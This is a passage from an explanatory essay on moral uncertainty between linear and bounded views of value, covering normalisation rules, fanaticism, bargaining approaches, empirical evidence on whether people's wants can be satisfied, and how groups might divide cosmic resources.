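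They then compare two options. The safety-focused option gives a 5% chance of the best feasible future, a 90% chance of Common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future. The last two rows of the table give each option's expected value on each view.

| | Linear | Upper and lower limit | Upper limit only |
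|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| Safety-focused option | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Upside-focused option | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 |

Averaging across the three views gives the safety-focused option 0.53 and the upside-focused option −333. Almost all of the difference comes from the third view, on which a 10% chance of the worst future counts as a loss of 1,000. If the other two views shared the remaining credence equally, a credence of about 1 in 5,300 in the third would make the safety-focused option better. So non-linear views can also dominate the average.

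### Other ways to set the scale

The average above treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as the same size on all three views. Range normalisation instead equalises the gap between the worst and best feasible futures, which here means dividing the third view's numbers by 10,001 and the others' by 2. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a rule of this kind for the options in a single decision. A similar rule equalises the gap between the worst future and extinction.

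Variance normalisation divides the values each view assigns to outcomes by their standard deviation under a fixed prior, a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Outcomes one standard deviation apart then differ by the same amount on every view.

Pairwise normalisation relies on judgments about where two views agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the linear view and the view with only an upper limit agree on how bad bad things are, because both count them linearly. Making them agree on the worst future means multiplying the linear view's numbers by 10,000. The two views with an upper limit agree on all good futures, so their numbers stay the same. The linear view then has by far the highest stakes. This match is also attractive because it values Common-sense utopia at 1 on the linear view and 0.8 on the other two, so all three views nearly agree about a small good future and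 differ over large ones.

The next table shows the combined values each rule gives in the example, rescaled so that extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. The two priors used for variance normalisation are illustrative. Both give the best future a 1% chance and, after the worst future's share, split the remaining probability equally between Common-sense utopia and extinction.

| Rule | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Common-sense utopia |
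|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 | 0.53 |
| Equal gap from worst to best | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Equal gap from worst to extinction | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Equal variance, worst future 1% likely | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Equal variance, worst future 0.01% likely | 0.19 | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| Pairwise | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill, using their own assumptions, find that variance normalisation makes the options almost equally attractive, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead. The two variance rows show how much this depends on the prior. With these figures, the verdict changes when the prior chance of the worst future is about 1 in 2,500. Surprisingly, the upside-focused option does better when the prior makes disasters more likely, because this increases the spread of values on the third view and the rule then scales that view down further.

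Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour variance normalisation because they want each theory to have an equal say. They formalise "equal say" in two ways, and only variance normalisation follows from reasonable axioms under both. Their conclusion is tentative, and *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked with them on the problem, reports that the search produced no clear winner.

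They also argue that a rule should set the scale once for all the decisions a person might face. Setting it separately for each decision, as Lockhart did, can produce cycles. When there are only two options, every theory that prefers one of them gets the same stake, so the decision becomes a vote weighted by credence. Suppose someone divides their credence equally between three theories, which rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

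### When the universe turns out to be larger

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first three rules in the table because those rules depend on how much of the universe humanity can reach. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under these rules, someone who learned this would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its earlier weight in any choice between options of a known size.

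Suppose someone must choose between one good star for certain and a 10% chance of a thousand good stars, with extinction otherwise. They are unsure whether value is linear in the number of good stars, r, or equal to 1 − 2^(−r), so they scale the two views to make the gap between extinction and the best future the same on both. If the reachable universe holds a thousand stars, this favours the gamble when their credence in the linear view is above about 80%. If it holds a trillion, it favours the gamble only when their doubt about the linear view is below about 1 in 4 billion, even though neither option involves the extra stars.

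This is a good objection for options of a fixed size, but it doesn't apply to every decision. Raising the chance of the best feasible future by one percentage point is worth 0.01 on both views, however many stars there are, so learning that the universe is larger wouldn't change how such options compare.

It also doesn't show that normalizing by variance is better than normalizing by range. If people update the prior when they learn about astronomy, the linear view's standard deviation grows with the size of the universe, and the view's weight shrinks just as it does under the range rule. Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid this by keeping the prior fixed, but a range rule could also use a fixed set of possible universes. The fixed prior has to cover universes far larger than ours. If it includes every finite size, the range of the linear view is infinite, and the range rule gives that view no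 weight. Its variance is also infinite, unless the chance that the universe is at least N times as large as ours falls faster than 1/N².

According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one theory dictate every choice must sometimes let unavailable options affect which available option is best.

### Whether the fairest rules favour linear views

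Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the fairest ways of handling this uncertainty are themselves fussy. They say that under both the variance and pairwise rules, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the linear view than on either bounded view. The linear view should therefore have the most influence on choices between options that are all better than extinction. This fits the last column of the table, where common-sense utopia counts as mostly great only under the first rule.

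Under variance normalisation, the best future is an extreme outlier on the linear view because most ordinary futures have values close to 0. With the 1% prior, it is 7 standard deviations from extinction on the linear view and 2.4 on the view with both limits. A different prior can reverse this. If someone gives the best feasible future a 10% chance, Common-sense utopia 89% and extinction 1%, the gap is 3.3 standard deviations on the linear view and 9.9 on the view with both limits, because on that view almost all the probability lies between 0.8 and 1. So the gap is larger on the linear view if near-best futures are rare and extinction is a serious possibility, which people who already accept the case for fussiness are more likely to believe.

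The pairwise argument has a different weakness, because two views can agree in more than one place. The linear view and the view with both limits give the best future, extinction and the worst future the same relative values, 1, 0 and −1. Matching the views on these three outcomes leaves the linear view's numbers unmultiplied, and the upside-focused option then scores −333, compared with 0.50 under Moorhouse and MacAskill's matches. They could answer that this agreement is an accident of how large the universe is. That is probably right, but it means that someone has to judge which agreements count. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli proposed matching theories on sets of options that they rank alike. He abandoned the proposal in 2010 because two theories may share several such sets that give inconsistent comparisons, a problem that MacAskill also pointed out in 2014.

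Moorhouse and MacAskill call these comparisons "very thorny" and don't draw strong conclusions. They are more confident that the choice of rule matters, since plausible rules differ on which option is best.

### Rules that resist domination

One way to avoid comparing theories is to act on the theory with the highest credence, but the result then depends on how finely someone divides up the theories. A person with 30% credence in the linear view and 70% in bounded views would follow the linear view if the 70% were split evenly among a dozen bounded views with different limits, but not if the bounded views counted as one theory. The rule also ignores stakes, so it follows a theory with 51% credence even if the options differ only slightly in value on that theory and enormously on the one with 49%.

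Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, formally define the problem that the rule avoids. They call some theories dominant if the overall ranking of options is the same as the ranking from those theories alone and differs from the ranking from the remaining theories. A method is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options someone starts with, it is possible to add theories with a total credence of at most k that become dominant. It is "Pascalian" if it is k-fanatical for every k above zero. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian.

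Two proposed alternatives to expected choiceworthiness are the k-trimmed mean and the median. The k-trimmed mean drops the theories that rate an option lowest and those that rate it highest, up to a total credence of k at each end, and averages the rest. The median is the rating with at most half the credence above it and at most half below. For example, a firefighting robot might have 99% credence in a utilitarian theory and 1% in a duty-based one. Four people may be trapped in the room on the left, and one person is certainly trapped in the room on the right. The utilitarian theory rates going left at −1 and going right at −2, while the duty-based theory rates them at −10,000 and −1,000. The robot goes right if it maximises expected choiceworthiness (about −12 for right against −101 for left), but left if it uses the median or the 10% trimmed mean.

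Szabo and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean is fanatical only for credences above k, and that the median is not fanatical for any credence below one half. If someone uses the trimmed mean to choose between Common-sense utopia and a gamble on the best feasible future, a linear view can dominate only if their credence in it exceeds k. If k is 10%, a linear view with 9% credence has no influence on the gamble's score. With 11% credence, the view is not fully trimmed, and it decides the choice if the views agree on the value of the utopia.

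If one theory has more than half the credence, the median depends only on that theory, which Szabo and colleagues accept may be a serious drawback. Using the median can also lead someone to make a series of choices that is bad on every theory. Suppose three theories have equal credence, and each of three offers is worth 1 on two theories and −10 on the third, with the −10 falling on a different theory each time. The median value of each offer is 1, so the person accepts all three, for a total of −8 on every theory.

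Both alternatives also assume that the theories share a scale. In the three-view example, the safety-focused option has the higher median (0.77 against 0.6) if the gap from extinction to the best future is equal on every view, but the upside-focused option has the higher median under range normalisation.

### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, propose a method that needs no common scale. They imagine that a representative of each theory bargains with the others over what the person will do. The method applies a standard result from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. For each option, it takes each theory's gain over a disagreement point, which represents what happens if the talks fail, raises that gain to the power of the person's credence in the theory, and multiplies the results:

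(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the option's values on the two theories, d₁ and d₂ are the values of the disagreement point, and p₁ and p₂ are the credences. The best option has the largest product. Multiplying all of one theory's values by a million multiplies every product by the same factor, so it doesn't change which option is best.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a choice between two options on which the theories disagree, where the disagreement point gives each theory its worst available result. They show that the bargaining solution is then a lottery that picks each theory's preferred option with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. Someone with 10% credence in the linear view would therefore gamble on the best feasible future with 10% probability and otherwise keep Common-sense utopia, however much value the linear view assigns to that future. Many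 people would find it odd to leave the survival of humanity to such a lottery, but it stops a low-credence theory from determining the choice on its own.

A good compromise option makes a lottery between the two theories' favourite options unnecessary. In one example, each theory assigns a value of 1 to its own favourite, 0 to the other theory's favourite, and 0.7 to a third option. The solution picks the third option whenever the credence in each theory is between 30% and 70%.

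The main difficulty is choosing the disagreement point, since nothing in reality corresponds to a breakdown of these imaginary talks. If the disagreement point is extinction, the probability of taking the gamble rises from 10% to 12.5%. The choice can make a much larger difference in other cases. Suppose we have equal credence in the linear view and in 1 − 2^(−r), and their representatives bargain over 10^22 stars, each of which can serve only one view. If neither side gets anything when the talks fail, the solution gives the bounded view about 73 stars and the linear view the rest, because further stars add almost no value on the bounded view. Even with only 1% credence in the linear view, the bounded view gets about 79 stars. But if each side gets half the stars when the talks fail, the split stays at half unless the linear side can offer something else, because giving up any star is a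 loss on the bounded view, however tiny.

Some related proposals start by dividing a person's resources among moral theories. In the approach Plant (2022) explores in *Wheeling and dealing*, each theory's representative receives a share in proportion to the person's credence in that theory before bargaining begins. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses whether a donor whose two theories disagree only about charities should split her giving 60–40 between them. Such a split works well for money but is harder to apply to a single decision that puts the whole future at risk.

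In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was somewhat less prone to fanaticism but inferior overall to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the later journal version, also called *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they say that which of the two is better is an open question.

### Trades between possible universes

Nick Bostrom and Ord proposed a looser version, the moral parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and then vote. The result can depend on whether they settle one decision at a time or agree on a single plan covering every situation the person might face.

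*Beyond Astronomical Waste*, by the computer engineer Wei Dai, restates an argument that depends on the delegates agreeing on a plan in advance. Suppose they don't know whether the universe holds 10^22 usable stars or 10^30, and think the two equally likely. The linear and bounded views each have half the votes. The linear delegates could offer all their influence in the smaller universe for one extra percentage point of influence in the larger one, and they would expect to gain about two million times as many stars as they lose. Delegates for a bounded view with a low limit care about equally about both cases, so they would gladly accept, and the bounded view would decide everything if the universe turned out to be the smaller one.

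Dai suggests that someone who learns that the universe is finite and fairly small might act as if this trade had taken place, and give the linear view little influence. A footnote in Forethought's edition of the essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill offers the same reasoning as a way to resist their conclusion that more is at stake on the linear view. This reasoning reverses the effect of the discoveries of the 1920s. Learning that the universe is larger reduces the linear view's weight in choices of a fixed size under range normalisation, but increases its influence under the trade.

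Dai notes that a total utilitarian may not accept the argument. One reason is that nobody made the deal, and now that the size of the universe is known, honouring it gains nothing by the linear view's standards. But a policy of refusing all such trades was worse by both views' standards before anyone knew the facts.

The argument also depends on which universes we compare ours with. Ours is tiny compared with a universe that could support unlimited computation, so the linear delegates would have traded away their influence here. They would have gained influence here if the alternative were the single galaxy that many astronomers believed in before the 1920s, because our universe is vast by comparison. Any chance of infinite value strengthens Dai's conclusion, because linear delegates would give up their influence in every finite universe for slightly more influence in an infinite one.

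## Whether people's actual preferences can be satisfied

Linear and bounded views are claims about what is good, but people's preferences for themselves and others may follow neither. Forethought calls preferences easily satiable if a small share of all resources would almost fully satisfy them, and it expects that a future shared by many groups could satisfy such preferences with few resources. Preferences also matter to subjectivists, who think that what is good depends on what people would want after careful reflection.

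People's wants for their own lives may level off as they get richer, and their concern for others may level off as the number of others grows. Either pattern could be a settled preference, or it could come from limited imagination and disappear on reflection. Most of the evidence is about wealth.

### Whether happiness stops rising with money

Richer people tend to report being happier, and researchers disagree about whether the link ever ends. *Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth 2024) compared 33,269 American adults with two wealthy groups, one of 2,129 people and one of 49. The wealthy groups were happier than even people earning over $500,000 a year. The happiness gap between wealthy and middle-income participants was nearly three times the gap between middle- and low-income participants. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires?* reports average life satisfaction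 of just above 4 out of 7 for people on low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthy groups.

The comparison at the top is weaker than it looks. The larger wealthy group appears to be the sample in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018), which also had 2,129 members. Nearly half of them had a net worth between $1.5 million and $2.9 million, and about a third had an income below $50,000. Many were probably no richer than the Americans earning over $500,000 whom they outscored. They also lived in 17 countries and answered a bank's commercial survey, so part of the gap may come from who took part.

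Among the millionaires, extra wealth made little difference. Average satisfaction across the wealth bands ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 out of 7. In a second survey, of 2,026 millionaires, average happiness ranged from 7.72 to 8.03 out of 10. Only people with more than $8 million in one survey, and more than $10 million in the other, were happier than the least wealthy millionaires.

Donnelly and colleagues also asked people in the second survey how much more wealth would make them extremely happy, a 10 out of 10. The most common answer was ten times as much (27%), followed by five times (25%) and double (23%). The answers were much the same at every level of wealth, which suggests that people's idea of enough rises as they get richer. People also seem to overestimate how much happier more wealth would make them, since those worth over $10 million were only slightly happier than those worth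 $1 million to $1.9 million.

### Happiness and the logarithm of income

The best-known claim that happiness stops rising with income comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton. In 2010 they analysed more than 450,000 responses to a survey that asked Americans yes-or-no questions about their feelings the day before. Happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), Killingsworth prompted people on their smartphones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale. Average happiness kept rising in a straight line with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

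The two sides then worked together on Killingsworth's data from 33,391 employed American adults. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) concluded that happiness levels off at around $100,000 only for the least happy 15–20% of people. For the happiest 30%, it rises faster above that income than below it, and the two effects roughly cancel in the average. Kahneman and Deaton's questions had been too easy to answer positively. People on high incomes already scored 89% of the maximum for positive feelings, so the survey could detect falls in misery but not gains in happiness.

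Even the exception for unhappy people is in doubt. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that Killingsworth and colleagues took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. Their method also allowed happiness to jump at the threshold, and among the least happy it did. When Arslan estimated the shape of the curve from the data, a flattening curve did not fit clearly better than a straight line. Too few people had incomes above $200,000 to determine the curve's shape there.

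Other datasets give mixed results. Proto and Rustichini (2013), in *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction*, found that average life satisfaction rises with national income up to about $15,000 per person and then flattens. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites time-use studies in the US and Germany that found no link between income and daily happiness. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* argues that there is no turning point, contradicting an earlier analysis of a worldwide poll that found one.

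Comparisons between people at one time also can't show what would happen if everyone became richer. Some of the benefit of a high income may come from having more than others, which not everyone can do.

The effects of income on happiness are small in any case. In Killingsworth's data, median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000, or about 1.2 points for every doubling of income. Kahneman and Deaton found that a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as a headache.

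These data reveal little about how cosmic wealth would affect happiness. Multiplying someone's resources by 10^22 means doubling them about 73 times, which would add about 90 points at 1.2 points per doubling. But the least happy 15% of people already reach about the middle of the scale, so the typical person has fewer than 50 points left to gain. At that rate, they would reach the top of the scale before their income had grown two-trillion-fold. Either happiness levels off before that or the scale stops measuring it, and nobody can tell which from surveys of people alive today.

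### When diminishing returns amount to a limit

When happiness rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income, each extra dollar adds less happiness than the last. Killingsworth told CBS News that a given sum appears to bring far more happiness to people who start with less. But a logarithm has no upper limit, so diminishing returns do not show that wants can be satisfied.

Economists often describe how quickly returns diminish with a number called relative risk aversion, written η (eta). If η is constant, the utility of an income c is:

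u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), or ln(c) when η = 1

When η is 1, doubling someone's income always adds the same utility. When η is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the total gain has an upper limit. Someone whose income rises from c₀ to c then gets this share of everything that more money could ever give them:

1 − (c₀/c)^(η−1)

The table gives the results for several values of η.

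| η | Rise in income that gives half the possible gain | Share of the possible gain from 10 times the income | Share from 10^22 times the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 1.01 | 10^30 times | 2% | 40% |
| 1.1 | 1,024 times | 21% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 4 times | 68% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 2 times | 90% | almost 100% |

If η is just above 1, utility has an upper limit in theory, but the limit hardly matters in practice. A small error in estimating η can therefore determine whether we describe a person as satisfied with a fairly modest income or as someone who would always notice having more. Economists infer η from how people insure, invest and save, and their estimates range from below 1 to well above it. Even a precise estimate would be based on choices about ordinary sums of money, so it would apply to the resources of whole galaxies only if η stayed constant up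 to that scale.

Suppose someone earning $50,000 a year is offered a coin toss that will either halve their income or raise it to some larger amount. If η is 1, they should accept when the larger amount is more than $100,000. If η is 2, they should refuse however large the prize is, because halving their income would lower their utility by as much as unlimited income could raise it.

The happiness data suggest that η is about 1 if people want to maximise their average happiness. If they also dislike taking risks with their happiness, η is higher. For example, if a person's happiness grows with the logarithm of income and the value they place on happiness follows a curve like 1 − 2^(−r), their choices between gambles have a constant η above 1, and their utility has an upper limit. The surveys measure how happy people are but not how willing they are to risk that happiness, so they can't show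 whether utility has a limit.

The formula also fails near zero. If η is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as income approaches zero, so no prize could justify any chance of losing everything. Giving extinction a value of zero therefore requires adding a positive number to the count of stars. If η is 2 and the number added is one, the result is r/(r + 1), one of the bounded functions that make a single well-used star worth half of all possible value.

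### How much money people say they want

Another approach is to ask people how much would be enough. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed an American survey of 11,865 people that ran for 16 years. Respondents reported which of ten goods, such as a holiday home, a second car or foreign travel, they had and which they wanted. The economist Richard Easterlin had used the same survey to argue that wants grow as fast as incomes, leaving people about two goods short of what they want however much they earn. Bain and Bongiorno say he used only selected parts of the data. In the full survey, people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants, and about a third of people had none.

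A list of ten goods is a poor test of whether wants have a limit, because someone who has all ten might still want a private island. Reviewers made this objection, and Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, replies that it applies equally to Easterlin. That is fair, but it means the objection weakens both conclusions. The survey's general questions provide better evidence, since only about half of respondents said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average.

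Bain and Bongiorno's earlier study avoids the problem of a short list. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (2022), they asked 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money they would want in it from lottery prizes that rose tenfold at each step, from $10,000 to $100 billion. ZME Science's *How much money do you need for an ideal life?* explains that the researchers used a lottery so that people would not think about the long hours or crimes it might take to get rich. They also told people that every prize had the same odds, so choosing a smaller one was no safer.

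In 86% of countries, most people chose $10 million or less. The share who wanted as much as they could get ranged from 8% to 39% by country, and fewer than a quarter of all participants chose $100 billion. Those who did tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence.

People may choose a smaller prize because they expect a large one to bring trouble. Haesevoets, Dierckx and Van Hiel (2022), in *Do people believe that you can have too much money?*, asked 1,504 people across five studies to imagine winning different jackpots. Expected happiness rose with the size of the jackpot up to a point and then fell. If it fell because people worry about envy or losing friends, then they dislike being much richer than everyone around them, and they might want far more money if everyone else were equally rich.

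The survey answers nevertheless suggest that a very rich civilisation could satisfy most people with a small share of its wealth. Giving eight billion people $10 million each would take $80,000 trillion, about 200 times the world's present wealth. Forethought expects that after advanced AI automates the economy, the people making society's decisions could be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. If the world became a million times richer, $10 million each would take 0.02% of its wealth. This assumes that money would still buy what it buys now, which would not hold for things that are scarce by nature, such as a house on a famous beach.

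People also give modest answers about goods other than money. *Our idea of perfection is surprisingly modest* (Decoherency, 2018) reports that the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues found that people wanted about 75% of a good thing such as health or happiness. On average, their ideal lifespan was 90 years. When they imagined a pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median rose only to 120.

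Someone who says at 40 that their ideal lifespan is 120 might well want another year if they reached 119 in perfect health, and then another. If they would always accept one more year, 120 is not really their ideal lifespan. There are no 119-year-olds with young bodies to ask, so it is hard to know whether to believe what people say at 40.

### Whether concern for others levels off

People's wants for themselves usually level off faster than their altruistic wants, so very rich people might eventually spend most of their extra money on others. Forethought thinks this is a reason to expect a larger share of resources to go to altruistic ends in future, but not a strong reason to expect most resources to. It treats the giving of today's billionaires as weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth would not change the share much. It estimates that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion,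 which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

The 6% share doesn't depend much on the assumed return. It would be about 10% at a 3% return and about 4% at 7%. A bigger problem is that the billionaires probably reinvest most of the rest, since they can't consume anything close to $750 billion a year. If they spent $100 billion a year on themselves, their giving would be half their consumption. Some may also plan to give away their fortunes later, or at death. So the figure shows that billionaires aren't giving much now, but not that they care little for others compared with their own consumption.

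Forethought also says that within rich countries, wealthier people may even give away a smaller share of what they have. Its essay on moral public goods, which are goods that many people want to exist for moral reasons, describes a pattern in which people give a fixed share of their resources whatever the price of doing good. Suppose someone gives $1,000 a year to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000, then learns of another that does so for $50. If they give a fixed share, they would still give $1,000 a year, even though it would now save 20 lives a year instead of one every five years.

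Forethought supports this by observing that people rarely give much more after learning that some charities are far more effective than they had thought. That is plausible, but it is a general impression rather than a study result. People may also doubt the claim, or give out of loyalty to a cause, so their behaviour may not show how they would respond if they believed their money could do more good.

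Forethought explains how a fixed share could arise. In its model, a person contains two agents who bargain over the budget, one that cares only about the person's own projects and one that cares only about shared moral goals. If each agent's utility is the logarithm of what is spent on its goals, they settle on the split that maximises a × ln(x) + b × ln(g), where x is spending on personal projects, g is spending on shared goals, and a and b are the agents' bargaining weights. This gives personal projects a share of a/(a + b), however large the budget is. If the moral agent's utility is linear instead, the share spent on moral goals grows with wealth.

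Even a fixed share would not show whether a person's concern has a limit. Choices without risk show only how someone ranks the options, so any function that gives the same ranking predicts the same choices. For example, x^a × g^b grows without limit and (x^a × g^b) / (1 + x^a × g^b) never reaches 1, but both predict the same budget. Researchers would have to offer the person gambles to tell the two functions apart.

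In Bain and Bongiorno's lottery, anyone with a strong wish to help others had a reason to choose $100 billion, since they could keep $10 million and give away the rest. More than three-quarters of people chose a smaller prize. Perhaps they don't care much about what the extra money could do for others, but the question asked about their own ideal life, so many may not have thought of giving the money away. Some might have chosen $100 billion if reminded that it could pay for vaccines.

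Scope insensitivity is the tendency to value a benefit about equally however many it helps. In an experiment that Russell and Isaacs cite, people offered no more to save 20,000 birds than others offered to save 2,000. If these offers measure what people value, the additional 18,000 birds are worth nothing to them. One possible cause is what psychologists call psychic numbing, in which feelings do not keep growing as the number of victims grows.

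There is good reason to doubt that the payments measure value. If people offered the same amount for any number of birds, ten appeals for 2,000 birds each would raise ten times as much as one appeal for 20,000, for the same number of birds saved. Someone who noticed this would probably want to change one of their answers. A real limit on the value of birds would depend on the number of birds, not the number of appeals. The payments may instead reflect how much people want to support a good cause, or how much they have set aside for birds this year.

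This does not show that people's concern is linear, since someone might want to correct the inconsistency between the appeals and still think that the millionth bird matters less than the hundredth.

### Wants that only great wealth would reveal

Preferences that nobody acts on now could still determine how people use cosmic resources. Suppose someone's wellbeing has no ceiling and rises by 1.2 points with every doubling of income, as in Killingsworth's data, plus one point for every extra $1 billion a year. At an income of $250,000 a year, the linear part would add only 0.00025 points, which no survey could detect. If income then rose to $1 trillion a year, the doublings would add about 26 points and the linear part about 1,000. So a preference too weak to detect today could account for almost all of the person's gain in wellbeing.

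Forethought gives examples of self-interested desires that might not level off. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want more and more copies of themselves. Others might want to collect galaxies or build shrines to themselves. People who want to own more art than a rival may never be satisfied, because the rival can always buy more. Hornsey's finding about ideal lifespans suggests that few people now want thousands of years of life, but a small minority may be enough to matter. If one person in a hundred has a linear desire, that person will still want another galaxy when the other 99 have all they need.

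Technology might also change what people want, since they may one day be able to edit their own minds. They could make themselves easier to satisfy, or they could give themselves a desire that no amount of resources would fully satisfy. We can't learn from surveys of present preferences which they would choose.

### What reflection might change

Reflection could push people's preferences toward linearity or away from it. Someone who sees that their concern for birds depends on how many appeals they receive may decide to care in proportion to numbers. They may then learn that this would commit them to giving up Common-sense utopia for a slightly greater than 1 in 10^22 chance of the best future, and decide that their concern should level off after all.

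If subjectivism is true, there may be no single answer for everyone to reach. Forethought lists the exact shape of any diminishing returns among the questions on which people could disagree even if they reasoned carefully and agreed on the facts. Two people might both conclude that value has a limit but place it 20 orders of magnitude apart, so that one would be content with a few star systems and the other would want most of the reachable universe.

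Whether people's preferences can be satisfied could depend heavily on other facts. MacAskill, for example, thinks he would be much more likely to have strong preferences about the cosmos after reflection if humans, aliens and AI systems would broadly converge on the same values. Otherwise, he expects his preferences to stay closer to common sense.

People may also decline to act on the views they would reach after reflection. Forethought suspects that most people today would reject the idea of reflecting on what is good, expect their views to survive it unchanged, or see their idealised selves as undesirably alien. It expects that people would often be unmoved even if those idealised selves had time to explain their arguments, and compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. If that is right, people's unreflective wants will strongly affect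 how they use resources. Those wants may be easier to satisfy than the ones people would have after reflection, but they are a poorer guide to what is good.

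## Dividing resources among groups with different values

If some groups have satiable wants and others have linear ones, they could share the future so that each gets nearly everything it wants. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives an easy case, in which most of society thinks Common-sense utopia has most of the value a future could have, and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians use all the other reachable galaxies as they think best. The utilitarians give up one galaxy in 20 billion, and the majority loses almost nothing because more galaxies would barely improve the future by its standards.

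### Bargaining over 20 billion galaxies

The Nash bargaining solution shows how such a split could come about. Suppose the satiable group values a galaxies at 1 − e^(−a), so that its first galaxy takes it 63% of the way to its limit. The linear group's value is its share of the 20 billion galaxies. If talks fail, both get nothing. The solution is the split with the greatest product of the two values:

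(1 − e^(−a)) × (1 − a / 20 billion)

The product peaks when a is about 24, the natural logarithm of 20 billion. Each group then has all but about a billionth of the value it could have.

Relative power hardly changes this. Suppose that if talks fail, the groups fight, the winner takes everything, and the satiable group has a 99% chance of winning. The bargain then gives the satiable group 28 galaxies, because it gains more from removing the 1% risk than from any number of extra galaxies. A million satiable groups, each with the same say as a single linear group, would together get about 24 million galaxies, or 0.12% of the total.

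If two groups have values that are linear in resources, and both get nothing if talks fail, they would each take half the galaxies. The future would then score 0.5 by each group's standard, just short of mostly great. With ten such groups, it would score 0.1 by each group's standard.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) contrasts the Nash product with the utilitarian rule, which chooses the option with the highest total utility. In the easy case, both rules give the satiable group 24 galaxies. With two linear groups, every split has the same total utility, so the utilitarian rule doesn't favor an equal division over giving one group everything.

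As with bargains between moral theories, the split changes if each group starts with half the resources, because the linear group then has to give something up to get more galaxies. The groups can still trade if they want different things. Forethought suggests that some groups might prefer resources close to home, star systems with rocky planets, or resources they can use soon. The linear group could then trade nearby stars for a much larger number of distant ones.

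### Trading over moral views

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In its example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering, and Paul eats meat but cares deeply about global poverty. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the deal makes the world better.

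People can trade even when they directly oppose each other on some issue. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam, which they both support.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applies similar reasoning to groups competing to control the future. Suppose that deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means removing most of the animals. Each side has an even chance of total victory and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting is worth 50 to each. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could therefore remove 60% of the suffering animals,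 starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and each side might value the outcome at about 60.

When the odds are less equal, the stronger side gets more. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, fighting is worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. On one of Tomasik's curves of possible compromises, the Nash solution gives the ecologists about 89 and the welfarists about 33. He accepts that such bargains reflect power rather than fairness.

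A group whose value grows with the square of its resources would rather fight for an even chance of winning everything than compromise and take half. Tomasik thinks such groups are rare.

Another obstacle is trust, which Ord divides into two kinds. Factual trust is about whether the other side is keeping its promise, and inspections or deposits forfeited for breaking the deal can help with it. Counterfactual trust is about whether the other side would have done the same thing without the deal, which contracts cannot settle. For example, Paul might have given up meat anyway. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts impossible to break, but this would help only with factual trust. A satiable group could still ask for something in return for leaving distant galaxies to others when it never planned to use them.

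### When both groups want everything

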